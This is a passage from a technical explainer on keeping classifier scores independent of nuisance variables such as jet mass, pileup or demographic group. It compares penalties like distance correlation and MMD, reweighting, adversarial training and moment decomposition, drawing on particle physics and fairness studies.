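With a small batch (the set of cases used for one training step), the estimate of squared distance correlation (dCorr²) is too high. If mass and score are independent and normally distributed, the estimate averages about 0.03 with 100 cases and 0.0016 with 2,000, because the bias is inversely proportional to batch size. Kasieczka and Shih used batches of 2,048 jets, which also made training numerically more stable. An unbiased estimator exists, but they found no practical benefit from it at this batch size. Kitouni and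 colleagues used larger batches, each containing 10–20% of the training data, for both distance correlation and their own method.

Physicists still use the penalty but have changed how they apply it. *Decorrelation of neural networks from particle lifetimes* (2026) applies it to a trigger at LHCb, a system that decides during data-taking which collisions to keep, so that the decision does not depend on how long a particle lived. The paper penalises dCorr rather than dCorr² to keep the pressure balanced throughout training, because the slope of the square shrinks to zero as dCorr approaches zero, while the slope of dCorr stays the same.

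A second use needs two scores that are independent of each other, so that physicists can estimate how many background events pass both thresholds from the events that fail at least one. For example, if 900 background events fail both, 100 pass only the first and 90 pass only the second, then about 100 × 90/900 = 10 should pass both. Even a slight correlation can spoil this estimate. *Machine learning method for enforcing variable independence in background estimation* (2025) reports that a small distance correlation is not enough to make the method valid, because the background can still have an unsuitable distribution over the two scores. It therefore adds a penalty for the mismatch between the estimated and actual background, and tests the result on collision data from the CMS detector. A general measure of dependence can thus be low even when the quantity the user needs is wrong, so it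 may be better to penalise errors in that quantity directly.

The same work replaced the search over fixed penalty weights with an algorithm that adjusts them during training, which made the results much more stable. *Search for resonant production of lepton-enriched semivisible jets in proton-proton collisions* (2026) uses this approach to look for new particles. It minimises the classification loss while keeping three distance correlations below set limits, one between the two scores and one between each score and the mass-like quantity in which a new particle would appear as a peak. A limit on dependence is easier to interpret than a penalty weight, since a weight of 100 does not by itself indicate how much dependence will remain.

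### Maximum mean discrepancy

Fairness researchers usually compare a few groups rather than a continuous range. A penalty for this case is maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which measures how different two samples of scores are:

MMD = ⟨k(x, x′)⟩ + ⟨k(y, y′)⟩ − 2⟨k(x, y)⟩.

Here x and x′ are scores from the first group, y and y′ are scores from the second, and k is a kernel, a function that is large when two scores are close. The Gaussian kernel is k(x, y) = exp(−(x − y)²/l²), where l is the kernel length. If the two groups have the same distribution, scores are as close across groups as within them, so with unlimited data the three terms cancel.

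Prost, Qian and colleagues (2019), in *Toward a better trade-off between performance and fairness with kernel-based distribution matching*, used this penalty in a framework that they called MinDiff. They wanted two groups to have equal false positive rates, so they computed the penalty only on negative cases:

loss = classification loss + λ MMD(scores of group 0, scores of group 1 | Y = 0).

An earlier penalty from Google targeted the correlation between score and group among the negative examples. In a comparison on census data from about 40,000 people, a small neural network predicted who earned more than $50,000, and the groups were men and women. Without a penalty, the network had 84.5% accuracy and a 12-point gap in false positive rates. The correlation penalty could not bring the gap below 2 points, and by then accuracy had fallen to about 65%. The MMD penalty reduced the gap to less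 than 1 point with accuracy still above 83%.

About three-quarters of the people in this dataset earned $50,000 or less, so a classifier that always answered "no" would be right about 76% of the time and have no gap. The heavy correlation penalty gave lower accuracy than this baseline. MMD kept most of the 8.5 points of accuracy that the unpenalised network gained over the baseline.

Prost and colleagues suspect that the correlation penalty fell short because it matches only the mean and variance of the two groups' scores. It actually matches only the means, because the correlation between a score and a two-valued group variable is zero whenever the group means are equal. Bechavod and Ligett's penalty on the difference between the groups' average distances from the decision boundary has the same limitation, but for a linear classifier it is convex, so training cannot get stuck in a poor local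 solution.

The kernel length determines how much of the distribution MMD compares. For the scores 0.2 and 0.4 in one group and 0.6 and 0.8 in the other, a length l of 10 gives an MMD of 0.003, which is almost exactly 2(difference in means)²/l², so a very long kernel has the same weakness as matching only means. With a length of 0.01, no two different scores count as close, and the MMD is 1 whether the groups are near each other or far apart, so it gives training no direction for moving the scores. Prost and colleagues got the best results with lengths between 0.1 and 0.5, near the standard deviation of the scores, and used 0.1. Replacing the Gaussian kernel with a Laplace kernel, exp(−|x − y|/l), made little difference.

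Replacing the kernel in MMD with −|x − y| gives 2∫(F₀(s) − F₁(s))² ds, which is twice the integrated squared difference between the two groups' cumulative curves. The flatness loss therefore amounts to an MMD between each bin and the whole sample, with a kernel that has no length scale to choose.

Two of Google's large production systems also used the penalty. In a classifier, the protected group's false positive rate was 5.22 times the majority's with the correlation penalty and 2.82 times with MMD, a clear improvement but still far from equal. Neither penalty harmed the main task. In a recommender system, the correlation penalty cut the gap in ranking accuracy between two sets of items by 60%, and MMD cut the remaining gap by 65%, leaving about 14% of the original.

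The kind of uniformity a penalty enforces depends on which cases it is computed on. *Fairness via In-Processing in the Over-parameterized Regime* (2022) computes it on positives to equalise false negative rates. *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box* (2025) computes it on all cases when the goal is independence, and with more than two groups it matches each group to the overall distribution. Penalties computed within one class have a problem when the network is large enough to fit its training data perfectly. Every training positive can then get a score near 1, so the groups match and the penalty is close to zero, even if the groups' scores differ on new cases.

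### Matching features instead of scores

Some penalties act on a network's internal features rather than its final score. CORAL, short for correlation alignment, compares the covariance matrices C₁ and C₂ of d features in two environments:

penalty = ‖C₁ − C₂‖² / (4d²),

where ‖ ‖² is the sum of the squared entries. Many versions match the means as well. CORAL needs no kernel, and it needs no labels in the second environment, which makes it useful when someone has collected data from a new hospital but nobody has diagnosed the cases yet.

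Matching means and covariances doesn't match whole distributions. A feature that is −1 or 1 with equal probability has the same mean and variance as a standard normal feature, but a threshold of 2 passes 2.3% of the normal cases and none of the ±1 cases. CORAL also ignores labels, so the objection *Risk Extrapolation* raises against matching features applies to it when the share of positives differs between environments.

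Sinigaglia, Ceccon and colleagues (2025), in *Simple and Effective Specialized Representations for Fair Classifiers*, match complete distributions using characteristic functions, which also underlie distance correlation. They push each group's features toward the same standard normal distribution, whose characteristic function is exp(−‖t‖²/2), instead of comparing the groups with each other. The penalty averages the squared difference between that function and the group's own characteristic function at randomly chosen frequencies t. The computation grows with the number of cases times the number of frequencies, while MMD requires comparing every pair of cases. The penalty doesn't use labels, so it too promotes independence rather than separation.

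### Reweighting without a penalty

Physicists often compare these penalties with planing, one of the oldest methods of decorrelation. Planing sorts the training cases of each class into bins of the nuisance variable and weights each case by one over the number of cases in its bin. If the variable is mass and a sample has 900 light and 100 heavy background jets, each light jet gets a weight of 1/900 and each heavy jet 1/100, so both bins count equally. Once the signal jets are weighted the same way, mass alone no longer helps to tell the classes apart. The classifier trains on the usual loss with these weights and doesn't need them when it is in use.

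Planing removes the incentive to infer Z, but the other inputs can still behave differently at different values of Z. The filter that checks a text passage by passage would still raise more false alarms on long documents, however much weight they had in training. Planing also has no λ to adjust, so users get only one compromise between accuracy and uniformity. That compromise can be a good one. In Kasieczka and Shih's jet test, planing performed as well as the distance correlation penalty at a similar level of uniformity, though the penalty could decorrelate further.

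Another simple option is to correct the score after training. Designed decorrelated taggers (DDT) fit a straight line to the background's scores as a function of mass and subtract the trend. A more flexible version subtracts the local threshold that passes a chosen share of the background, which handles curved relationships and several variables at once. Both methods need the value of Z for each new case.

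*Learning the Standard Model Manifold* (2026) tests four ways to decorrelate the scores of a model for detecting unusual collisions from mass: planing, DDT, the two combined and a penalty built into training. Without correction, the highest scores came mostly from particular mass ranges. All four methods lowered the model's peak sensitivity. The paper concludes that part of the uncorrected sensitivity had come from mass, and that the background estimates in a real search would have been unreliable without decorrelation.

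### What each method needs

All of the training methods need the value of Z for training cases, but none needs it after training. MinDiff needs it for only a fraction of the training cases.

| Method | What it evens out | Choices besides the penalty weight | Data needed at each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| uBoost | Signal efficiency at each target value | Number of neighbours and of target efficiencies | Whole training set |
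| Flatness loss | Score distribution in every bin | Bins or number of neighbours | Whole training set, when used with trees |
| Distance correlation | Any dependence of the score on Z | None essential | Large batches |
| MMD (MinDiff) | Score distributions of groups | Kernel and its length | Enough cases from every group |
| CORAL | Covariances of features | Which features to match | Enough cases from every environment |
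| Planing | Distribution of Z in each class | Bins | No minimum, since the weights are computed once |

Applying a penalty within one class requires class labels. For a continuous Z such as mass or text length, distance correlation is the simplest penalty to try first, since it needs no bins or kernel length scale. MMD suits a small number of groups.

Rare groups are difficult for both. If a group makes up 1% of the data, a batch of 256 contains two or three of its members. Even when the two groups have identical, normally distributed scores and the kernel length equals their standard deviation, the estimated MMD between 3 cases and 250 averages about 0.19, compared with 0.01 for 100 cases from each group. With so few cases, most of the penalty is noise. Drawing extra cases from the rare group into each batch gives a steadier estimate, but if the dataset has only a few dozen such cases, the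 classifier can memorise them and match their scores without becoming uniform on new ones.

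## How does training against an adversary remove a nuisance variable?

The penalties in the previous section measure dependence with a fixed formula. Adversarial training replaces the formula with a second neural network, the adversary, which learns to predict Z from the classifier's score. The classifier's penalty increases as the adversary gets better at predicting Z. Louppe and colleagues developed a version that works for continuous nuisance variables as well as groups.

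### The two-network game

The classifier f turns an input x into a score s. The adversary r receives only s and outputs a probability distribution over the possible values of Z. If Z is a category, the adversary is an ordinary classifier. If Z is continuous, the adversary outputs the means, widths and weights of several bell curves that add up to a distribution. Each network has its own loss:

L_f = average of −log p_f(y | x)

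L_r = average of −log p_r(z | s).

Training looks for the solution of

min over f, max over r: L_f − λ L_r.

The adversary affects only the second term, so it tries to make its own loss small. The classifier tries to make L_f small and L_r large. The algorithm alternates between them:

1. Draw a batch of cases, compute their scores, and adjust the adversary to predict Z better while the classifier stays fixed. Do this K times.
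2. Draw a new batch and adjust the classifier to lower L_f − λL_r while the adversary stays fixed.
3. Go back to step 1.

This aims at independence. To aim at separation instead, one computes L_r within a class.

### What a perfect adversary measures

If the classifier is fixed and the adversary is optimal, the adversary outputs the true distribution of Z at each score s. Its loss then equals the conditional entropy H(Z | s), the average uncertainty about Z that remains once the score is known.

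For example, suppose half of all texts are long, and a filter flags 60% of long texts and 20% of short ones. Three-quarters of the flagged texts are long, compared with a third of the others. The uncertainty about length is 1 bit before one sees the filter's decision and 0.88 bits afterwards. If the filter flagged long and short texts equally often, it would stay at 1 bit. Statisticians call the reduction, here 0.12 bits, the mutual information I(Z; s). It is zero only if s and Z are independent. With a perfect adversary, the classifier therefore minimises

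L_f − λ H(Z | s) = L_f + λ I(Z; s) − λ H(Z).

The last term is constant, so the penalty is the mutual information between the score and Z. This captures every kind of dependence between them and requires no bins or kernel.

With λ = 1, the main proposition of Louppe and colleagues follows from two limits. The classification loss cannot fall below H(Y | X), the uncertainty about the label that remains when all the inputs are available, and H(Z | s) cannot exceed H(Z). The total therefore cannot fall below H(Y | X) − H(Z). A classifier that reaches this bound meets both limits exactly, so it is as accurate as the inputs allow and its scores are independent of Z.

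The proof assumes that both networks can represent any function they need and that the adversary is at its optimum. Louppe and colleagues did not prove that their algorithm converges to the solution when the adversary takes only K steps at a time.

The ideal classifier in the proposition exists only if the true probability P(Y = 1 | X) is already independent of Z, because L_f reaches its minimum only at that score. Ordinary training would then find this classifier without an adversary, given enough data. In all other cases, the classifier can be optimal or independent of Z but not both, and λ sets the compromise between them.

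An imperfect adversary's loss L_r is higher than H(Z | s), so H(Z) − L_r underestimates the mutual information between Z and s. Z and s may therefore still be dependent even when the adversary performs at chance level.

### A case with no ideal classifier

Louppe and colleagues tested the method on points in a plane. Negative cases form a bell-shaped cloud around (0, 0), with a correlation of −0.5 between the two coordinates. Positive cases form a round cloud around (1, 1 + z), where the nuisance variable z follows a standard normal distribution. Changes in z move the positive cloud up and down, and the classifier does not receive z as an input.

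The first coordinate does not depend on z, and a cut-off of 0.5 on it is right 69% of the time at every value of z. A cut-off of 1.1 on the sum of the two coordinates is right 78% of the time on average, but it catches only 47% of the positives when z is −1 and 91% when z is 1. This more accurate rule is less uniform because the second coordinate is informative about both the label and z.

After ordinary training, the network's score distribution clearly changed with z. Louppe and colleagues then trained the network further against an adversary that modelled z with a mixture of five Gaussians. The score distributions at z = −1, 0 and 1 became almost identical because the network relied less on the second coordinate. The classifier's loss rose at first and later began to fall again. The adversary's loss approached the entropy of z, 1.419 nats, which is the loss expected when the score gives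 no information about z. The combined loss stayed above the theoretical bound, as it must when no ideal classifier exists.

### A net gain in a physics test

In the second experiment, the classifier had to distinguish jets produced by W bosons from ordinary jets. The nuisance variable was pileup, the extra particles from other simultaneous proton collisions. Half of the events had no pileup, and the other half had 50 extra collisions on average. Louppe and colleagues describe this as an extreme case.

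Lower accuracy can be worth accepting here because physicists have to know how much background to expect. Suppose a selection keeps 60 signal and 36 background events. The background varies by about √36 = 6 events by chance, so the signal stands out by 10 standard deviations. If uncertainty about pileup can shift the background by another 8 events, the combined uncertainty is √(36 + 64) = 10 events, and the signal stands out by only 6 standard deviations. With a less accurate classifier that keeps 48 signal events and the same background, but whose output doesn't depend on pileup, the signal would stand out by 8.

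Louppe and colleagues used a more careful version of this calculation, the approximate median significance, with 1,000 background and 100 signal events before selection. They applied the penalty only to background jets. Without the adversary, the significance peaked at about 7, whether or not the training data included pileup. With λ = 10 it peaked at about 7.8, averaged over five runs. With λ = 500 the peak was lower again, because the classifier had lost too much accuracy. The test shows that trading some accuracy for less dependence on pileup can raise the significance. It also shows that choosing λ requires a measure of the final goal, since neither the classification loss nor the adversary's loss would have identified 10 as the value to use.

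### An adversary for internal features

An earlier version of the idea acts on the network's internal features. In *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation*, Ganin and Lempitsky (2014) trained a network on labelled images from one environment and unlabelled images from another. The network has a shared part that computes features, a classifier that predicts the label from them, and an adversary that predicts which environment the image came from. Researchers call such networks domain-adversarial, as in the follow-up paper *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015).

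Ganin and Lempitsky train both networks together, rather than alternating between them, by putting a gradient reversal layer between the features and the adversary. The layer leaves the features unchanged in the forward pass and multiplies the gradient by −λ in the backward pass. One ordinary training step then improves the adversary and changes the features in the direction that makes the adversary's task harder. λ starts at 0, because the adversary's gradients are mostly noise early in training, and rises to 0.46 after a tenth of training and 0.99 after half.

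A network trained only on plain handwritten digits classified digits blended with colour photographs with 57.5% accuracy. Training with the adversary raised this to 81.5%, while training on labelled blended digits gave 98.9%. Across four such pairs of image collections, the adversary closed 29% to 66% of the accuracy gap between training on the first environment and training on the second. It failed to adapt a network from plain handwritten digits to photographs of house numbers. These experiments measured accuracy in the second environment, not whether error rates were equal.

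If the features are independent of Z, so is any score computed from them. The reverse isn't true, because a network's features can contain information about Z that its final layer ignores. Louppe and colleagues therefore consider it enough to apply the adversary to the score. When base rates differ, the objection to feature matching in *Risk Extrapolation* also applies to making the features independent of Z.

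### Why the training is unstable

Ordinary training minimizes one loss. Adversarial training looks for a saddle point, where the loss is at a minimum for one network and at a maximum for the other, and gradient steps don't always reach it. In the simplest example, one player chooses x to make the product xy small, and the other chooses y to make it large. The solution is x = y = 0. If both players take gradient steps at the same time with a step size of 0.1, each step moves them 0.5% further from the solution, and after 1,000 steps they are 145 times as far away as they started. If they take turns, they circle the solution without reaching it.

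A second problem is that the classifier's total loss has no lower limit. An adversary that gives the true value of Z a probability of 99% has a loss of 0.01. If the classifier reverses its scores, the same adversary gives the true value 1%, and its loss jumps to 4.6. With λ = 10, this lowers the classifier's total loss by 46, while guessing between two equally common labels gives a classification loss of only 0.69. The classifier can therefore lower its total loss by changing how its scores encode Z faster than the adversary can adapt, without removing any information about Z. Kasieczka and Shih warn that training can quickly diverge to a meaningless result.

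The usual remedies keep the adversary close to its optimum. Kasieczka and Shih first trained the classifier alone for 200 passes through the data, then the adversary alone for 20, then both for 200. In the last phase, the classifier's learning rate started at about a thirtieth of the adversary's, or a thousandth for a second network that worked on images. They tuned these settings by hand.

### Information that survives the adversary

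Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, tested whether the information is gone once an adversary's accuracy drops to chance. They trained networks on Twitter messages to predict either a message's sentiment or whether it mentioned another user. The nuisance variable was the writer's race, gender or age. The race labels were predicted from location and word choice, so they mostly reflected dialect. Each class contained equal numbers of messages from the two groups, so guessing the group was right 50% of the time.

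Elazar and Goldberg trained a network with an adversary on its internal features, then froze the network and trained a new classifier, the attacker, to predict the attribute from the same features. In the sentiment task, the adversary predicted race with 49.0% accuracy. An attacker with the same architecture and data reached 56.0%. On messages not used in the adversarial training, an attacker reached 59.7%.

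| Task and attribute | Attacker's accuracy without adversarial training | With adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mention, race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mention, gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mention, age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

Adversarial training thus removed between 16% and 59% of the attacker's advantage over guessing, although the adversary's accuracy was near 50% in all four cases. Ganin and Lempitsky had recommended high adversary error as one sign of successful adaptation, but these results show that this sign can be misleading.

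Stronger adversaries helped only somewhat. Making the adversary larger did not help with race in the sentiment task. Using five adversaries lowered the attacker's accuracy to 54.8%, but using two gave 57.4%, which was worse than using one. With ten, the network could not learn its main task, and the same happened in the sentiment task when λ was 5. Elazar and Goldberg also tested unbalanced data, in which 80% of each sentiment class came from a different group. The attacker's accuracy was still 60.6% with one adversary and 58.6% with five.

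They also tested whether the network had only memorised how to hide race in its training messages. It had not, since attackers recovered the attributes from those messages too. A likely explanation for the attackers' success is that the adversary has to follow features that keep changing, while an attacker can train for longer on fixed features. This would fit the runaway problem above, but the experiments don't establish it.

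The attacker's accuracy also limits how unequal the decisions can be. With two equally large groups, anyone can guess the group from a yes-or-no decision and be right with probability ½ + gap/2, where the gap is the difference between the groups' rates of positive decisions. If no attacker could exceed 56% accuracy, the rates could differ by at most 12 points. At 59.7% the limit is 19 points, and the true limit may be higher because a better attacker might exist. The gap could also be zero, if the final layer does not use the information the attacker found. The leak shows that the guarantee has failed, but finding out how much harm it does requires measuring the decisions themselves.

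### The comparison on W jets

Kasieczka and Shih repeated a study by ATLAS, one of the large experiments at CERN, to compare the main decorrelation methods on one problem. They simulated W jets and ordinary jets with masses between 50 and 300 GeV in a narrow range of momentum, and trained on 250,000 W jets and 110,000 background jets. The comparison included:

- two hand-designed measures of a jet's internal structure, one corrected with a straight line in mass and the other with a local threshold;
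- boosted trees, with and without uBoost;
- a neural network on a list of jet properties, with planing, an adversary or the distance correlation penalty;
- a larger neural network on images of the jets, with the same three options.

The adversary had 60 outputs, three for each of the 20 bell curves it used to model the jet's mass. Kasieczka and Shih measured background rejection with R50 and uniformity with 1/JSD50. They trained the distance-correlation networks six times for each penalty weight.

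The adversary and distance correlation gave about the same rejection at the same uniformity for both kinds of network. They also performed similarly on a second task, identifying jets from top quarks. Both methods did better than the simpler corrections and uBoost. When the penalty was strong enough to make the output almost independent of mass, the image network was no better than the smaller one, so at least part of its advantage had come from using mass.

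The difference was that the adversary required more work. It added another network and more than doubled the number of settings, while distance correlation added only one setting, the penalty weight. Kasieczka and Shih were comparing their own method with an adversary they had tuned by hand, which might have put the adversary at a disadvantage, but their results for the older methods closely matched those of ATLAS. There is therefore little reason to start with an adversary for a single recorded variable such as mass.

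Moreno, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Interaction networks for the identification of boosted H → bb̄ decays*, got a less favourable result for adversarial training. They trained a network to recognise jets from Higgs bosons and tried three ways to decorrelate it from mass. For each, they set the threshold to pass 1% of the background.

| Method | Higgs jets that pass | Uniformity (1/JSD) |
|---|---|---|
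| None | 82.8% | 4.5 |
| Adversary, λ = 10 | 76.5% | 124.6 |
| Reweighting the background by mass | 73.2% | 2,051 |
| Threshold that varies with mass | 75.6% | 29,265 |

The uniformity figures compare the background jets that pass with those that fail, so they are on a different scale from 1/JSD50. The adversary kept slightly more Higgs jets but left far more dependence on mass. Moreno and colleagues report results for only one value of λ, and a higher value might have narrowed the gap. The varying threshold does well almost by construction, but it requires the mass of each new jet, which physicists have. An adversary is more useful when Z will be unknown, as with pileup in the test by Louppe and colleagues.

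### Current use

Physicists have used adversaries in real experiments as well as in test problems. CMS, one of the two large general-purpose experiments at CERN, built an adversarial version of its jet classifier DeepAK8, in which a second network predicts the jet's mass. Schwarz (2020) shows in *New jet tagging techniques at CMS* that the background this version selects has a smooth mass distribution.

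For a newer classifier, CMS changed the training data instead. *Particle transformers for identifying Lorentz-boosted Higgs bosons* (2026) describes simulated Higgs-like and top-like particles with masses anywhere from 15 to 250 GeV, although the real Higgs boson and top quark each have one mass. No single mass then identifies the signal, so mass is less useful to the classifier. At a threshold that passes 1% of the background, the classifier keeps more than half of the jets in which a Higgs boson decays to W bosons. This approach is simple and avoids the saddle point, but it requires simulating cases at will, and a hospital, for example, can't produce scans of the same patients from a different machine.

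Other recent work has also moved away from adversaries. *Decorrelation of neural networks from particle lifetimes* (2026), a study of the LHCb trigger, considers distance correlation and moment decomposition. The review *Machine Learning* (2025) lists uBoost, corrections applied after training and specially simulated samples as widely used alternatives.

*A Numerical Rosenblatt Method for Forced Variable Independence* (2025) points out that adversaries and distance correlation both require retraining whenever the user wants independence from a different variable. Methods that transform the finished score avoid this. One of them, the conditional normalizing flow, learns a mapping that gives the scores the same distribution at every value of Z. In the simplest case, this amounts to replacing each score with its percentile among cases with the same Z. The mapping preserves the order of cases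 at a given Z, and therefore the AUROC there, but the user has to know Z for every new case.

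## What does uniformity cost, and when should some dependence be allowed?

If decisions are independent of Z but base rates differ between groups, some errors are unavoidable. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, prove a lower limit that holds for any classifier and any training method. If two groups receive positive decisions at the same rate, then

error₀ + error₁ ≥ |π₀ − π₁|,

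where error₀ and error₁ are the error rates in the two groups and π₀ and π₁ are their base rates.

To see why, suppose that 50 of 100 texts are harmful and a filter flags 30. Whichever texts it flags, it misses at least 20 harmful ones. More generally, if q is the share of texts that the filter flags, the distance between q and the base rate cannot exceed the error rate:

|π₀ − q| ≤ error₀ and |π₁ − q| ≤ error₁.

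Independence makes q the same in both groups. By the triangle inequality, the direct distance from π₀ to π₁ is no longer than the distance by way of q:

|π₀ − π₁| ≤ |π₀ − q| + |q − π₁| ≤ error₀ + error₁.

If a filter must flag the same share of two groups with base rates of 50% and 10%, its two error rates sum to at least 40 points, so at least one is 20% or more. A filter that knew every label could keep both at 20% by flagging 30% of each group. It would miss 20 harmful texts per 100 in the first group and flag 20 harmless ones per 100 in the second. If it flagged 10% of each group instead, the error rate would be 40% in the first group and zero in the second. If the first group made up only 1% of all texts, the overall error rate would then be just 0.4%, despite the 40% error rate in that group.

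Approximate independence sacrifices less accuracy. If the rates of positive decisions differ by g, the limit falls to |π₀ − π₁| − g, so a gap of 10 points would lower it from 40 to 30 in this example.

The limit doesn't apply to separation, which requires independence only among cases with the same label. A perfect classifier has a true positive rate of 100% and a false positive rate of 0% in every group, whatever the base rates. Separation can still reduce accuracy when the inputs are imperfect, as in Bechavod and Ligett's toy case, where it raised the error from 10% to 20%. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) notes that requiring equal accuracy doesn't rule out a perfect classifier either.

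### The cost in practice

Zhao and Gordon trained a network to predict from census data who earned at least $50,000, with an adversary that tried to infer each person's sex from the network's features. The base rates were 31.0% for men and 11.3% for women. The paper gives the sum and the difference of the two error rates, from which one can calculate each group's rate:

| Weight of the adversary | Error, men | Error, women | Gap in positive decisions |
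|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.5% | 8.0% | 18.9 points |
| 1 | 19.6% | 9.0% | 11.3 points |
| 5 | 20.0% | 9.5% | 3.2 points |
| 50 | 23.6% | 12.4% | 2.8 points |

Raising the weight from zero to 5 removed most of the gap and added only 2 points to the sum of the error rates, while the theoretical limit rose by almost 16 points, from 0.8 to 16.5. The actual increase was much smaller because the ordinary network already made far more errors than the limit requires. Raising the weight from 5 to 50 reduced the gap by only another 0.4 points and added 6.5 points to the sum. At that weight, the network did worse on women than a classifier that always answered "no", which would misclassify 11.3% of them. Users therefore can't tell from the limit how much a penalty will reduce accuracy, so it is worth trying several weights and measuring each group separately.

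### Levelling down

At every weight in the table, both groups had higher error rates than under ordinary training. Critics use the term levelling down for closing a gap by making the better-served group worse off. For example, if a classifier catches 80% of positives in one group and 60% in another, an adjustment might bring both to 70%. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) points out that the most accurate way to equalise true positive rates usually involves raising one rate and lowering the other. It argues that lowering the higher rate harms people without directly helping the worse-served group, and that this harm is avoidable.

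Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022) found a more extreme version in *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*. They trained networks on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, with penalties of different strengths on the difference in true positive rates between images labelled male and the rest. As the difference shrank, accuracy fell in every group, including the worst-served one.

Their explanation splits each group's error into three parts: noise N, from disagreement about the correct label; bias B, the model's systematic error; and variance V, the extra error that comes from training on one particular sample. The gap between groups A and B is then

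|(N_A + B_A + V_A) − (N_B + B_B + V_B)|.

In a small model, noise and bias account for most of the error, and both appear in the training data, where a penalty can act on them. A large network can fit every training image, and image collections usually keep only one label per image, so N and B are close to zero. The remaining gap, |V_A − V_B|, appears only on new images, so a penalty computed on the training set cannot measure it, as with the within-class penalties discussed earlier. The penalty can still make the classifier worse, possibly by adding noise to the training steps, as Zietlow and colleagues suggest. A worse classifier tends to have a smaller gap because random guessing has none.

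They got better results by using held-out images to find the worst-served group and generating more training images for it. This was the only method they tested that improved accuracy for the disadvantaged groups.

Results on tabular data are different. *Software Fairness Dilemma* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested eight methods, including an adversary and reweighting, on 44 tasks such as predicting income or credit risk. Depending on the method, the disadvantaged group's true positive rate rose substantially in 22% to 88% of tasks, while the advantaged group's rate fell substantially in 25% to 63%. This trade-off between groups fits Zietlow and colleagues' account, since tabular data have noisier labels and models rarely fit them perfectly. The two studies also use different measures, and a classifier can raise its true positive rate by flagging more cases, without becoming more accurate.

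Chen and colleagues then applied the best existing method only to the disadvantaged group. That group kept its gains, the other group lost nothing, and overall accuracy was similar to when they applied the method to everyone. This approach requires knowing each person's group at the time of the decision.

Medical researchers have moved towards setting a minimum standard of performance for every group instead of requiring equal performance across groups. *OxEnsemble* (2025), a study of medical image classifiers, recommends this because lower performance for all groups could lead to patient deaths. *Open Challenges on Fairness of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Applications* (2024) advises researchers to report average performance and each group's performance alongside any gap between groups.

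Levelling down can still be worthwhile when the unevenness itself causes the harm. In the Dalitz-plot measurement, for example, lowering the efficiency in the centre to match the corners can improve the result. There is no similar benefit in making a filter for harmful text catch fewer long documents.

### Allowing a smooth trend

Physicists who look for a new particle as a narrow peak in mass estimate the background by fitting a smooth curve to the masses on either side. The classifier must not create a false peak, but a share of background that rises or falls steadily with mass does no harm, because the fitted curve can follow it. Kitouni and colleagues therefore argue that full independence from mass is stricter than necessary. Their method, moment decomposition, penalises only departures from a polynomial trend:

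L = Σ_m ∫ (F_m(s) − F_m^ℓ(s))² ds.

Here F_m is the cumulative score curve in mass bin m, with mass rescaled to run from −1 to 1. F_m^ℓ is a polynomial in mass, fitted separately at each score s:

F_m^ℓ(s) = c₀(s) + c₁(s) m + c₂(s) (3m² − 1)/2 + …, up to order ℓ.

The first coefficient, c₀, is the average of F_m over the mass range, and c₁ is the slope. With ℓ = 0, the loss is zero only if the response is flat, and it equals the flatness loss up to a constant factor if all bins have the same width and number of cases. With ℓ = 1, the share of cases passing a threshold can change linearly with mass at no penalty, but a jump in one bin still adds to the loss. The user can also cap the slope or, with ℓ = 2, require the trend to keep rising or keep falling. This holds if 3|c₂| ≤ |c₁|, because the trend's derivative, c₁ + 3c₂m, then doesn't change sign between m = −1 and m = 1.

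A toy model shows how requiring a flat response can worsen classification. One input is normally distributed with mean 1 for signal, 0 for the first background and −4 for the second, and standard deviation 1 for all three. The first background is most common at low mass and the second at high mass. A threshold of 1 keeps half of the signal, 15.9% of the first background and almost none of the second. If the two backgrounds are equally common overall, the share of background that passes falls linearly from 15.9% at the lowest mass to almost zero at the highest, and averages 7.9%.

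To get a flat response from this input alone, the classifier would have to accept 15.9% of the second background too, which would double the total background without adding any signal. In the experiment, the network also received a second input that revealed mass, and with ordinary training it used this input in a way that created a false peak. Training with moment decomposition at ℓ = 0 removed the peak, but the network lost much of its ability to separate signal from background. With ℓ = 1, it performed as well as the best classifier that ignored the second input.

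Kitouni and colleagues also used the W-jet data from Kasieczka and Shih's comparison. They fitted a smooth curve to background jets alone and measured how much false signal the fit produced. When half of the W jets were kept, distance correlation and moment decomposition with ℓ = 0 could reject up to about 8 in 9 background jets without a significant false signal. Allowing a linear or quadratic trend let the classifier reject more background without creating a false signal. Kitouni and colleagues estimate that this would make a search about 5% more sensitive than one using an adversary, and 10–20% more sensitive than one using the other decorrelation methods. They caution that the gain depends on the range of masses and on whether physicists know where to look.

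These classifiers scored poorly on 1/JSD, the usual measure of uniformity in mass, even though their mass dependence did no harm. A trend is acceptable when a later step in the analysis can account for it. The text filter has no such step, so even a smooth rise in the false positive rate with length causes more false alarms on long documents.

### Giving the nuisance to the classifier

Ghosh, Nachman and Whiteson (2021), in *Uncertainty Aware Learning for High Energy Physics*, recommend the opposite of decorrelation. They give the classifier the nuisance parameter z as an input, so that it can learn the best score for each value:

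s(x, z) = p(x | z, signal) / [p(x | z, signal) + p(x | z, background)].

The true value of z is unknown, but it is the same for a whole set of recorded events. For example, z might describe an error in the detector's energy scale. Physicists can therefore estimate it along with μ, the strength of the signal:

1. Choose a value of z, score every recorded event as if that value were correct, and sort the scores into a histogram.
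2. Compare the histogram with the one that simulations predict for the same z and a chosen μ.
3. Repeat this for other values of z, and keep the best fit for each μ.

The comparison minimises

−ln L(μ, z) = −Σ_j [N_j ln(μS_j + B_j) − (μS_j + B_j) − ln N_j!] + (z − z₀)²/(2σ²),

where N_j is the number of recorded events in bin j of the histogram, and S_j and B_j are the numbers of signal and background events that simulations predict there. The last term reflects prior knowledge that z is near z₀, give or take σ. With an ordinary classifier, the counts N_j don't depend on z, so physicists can ignore ln N_j!. Here they have to keep it, because each new value of z changes the scores and therefore the counts.

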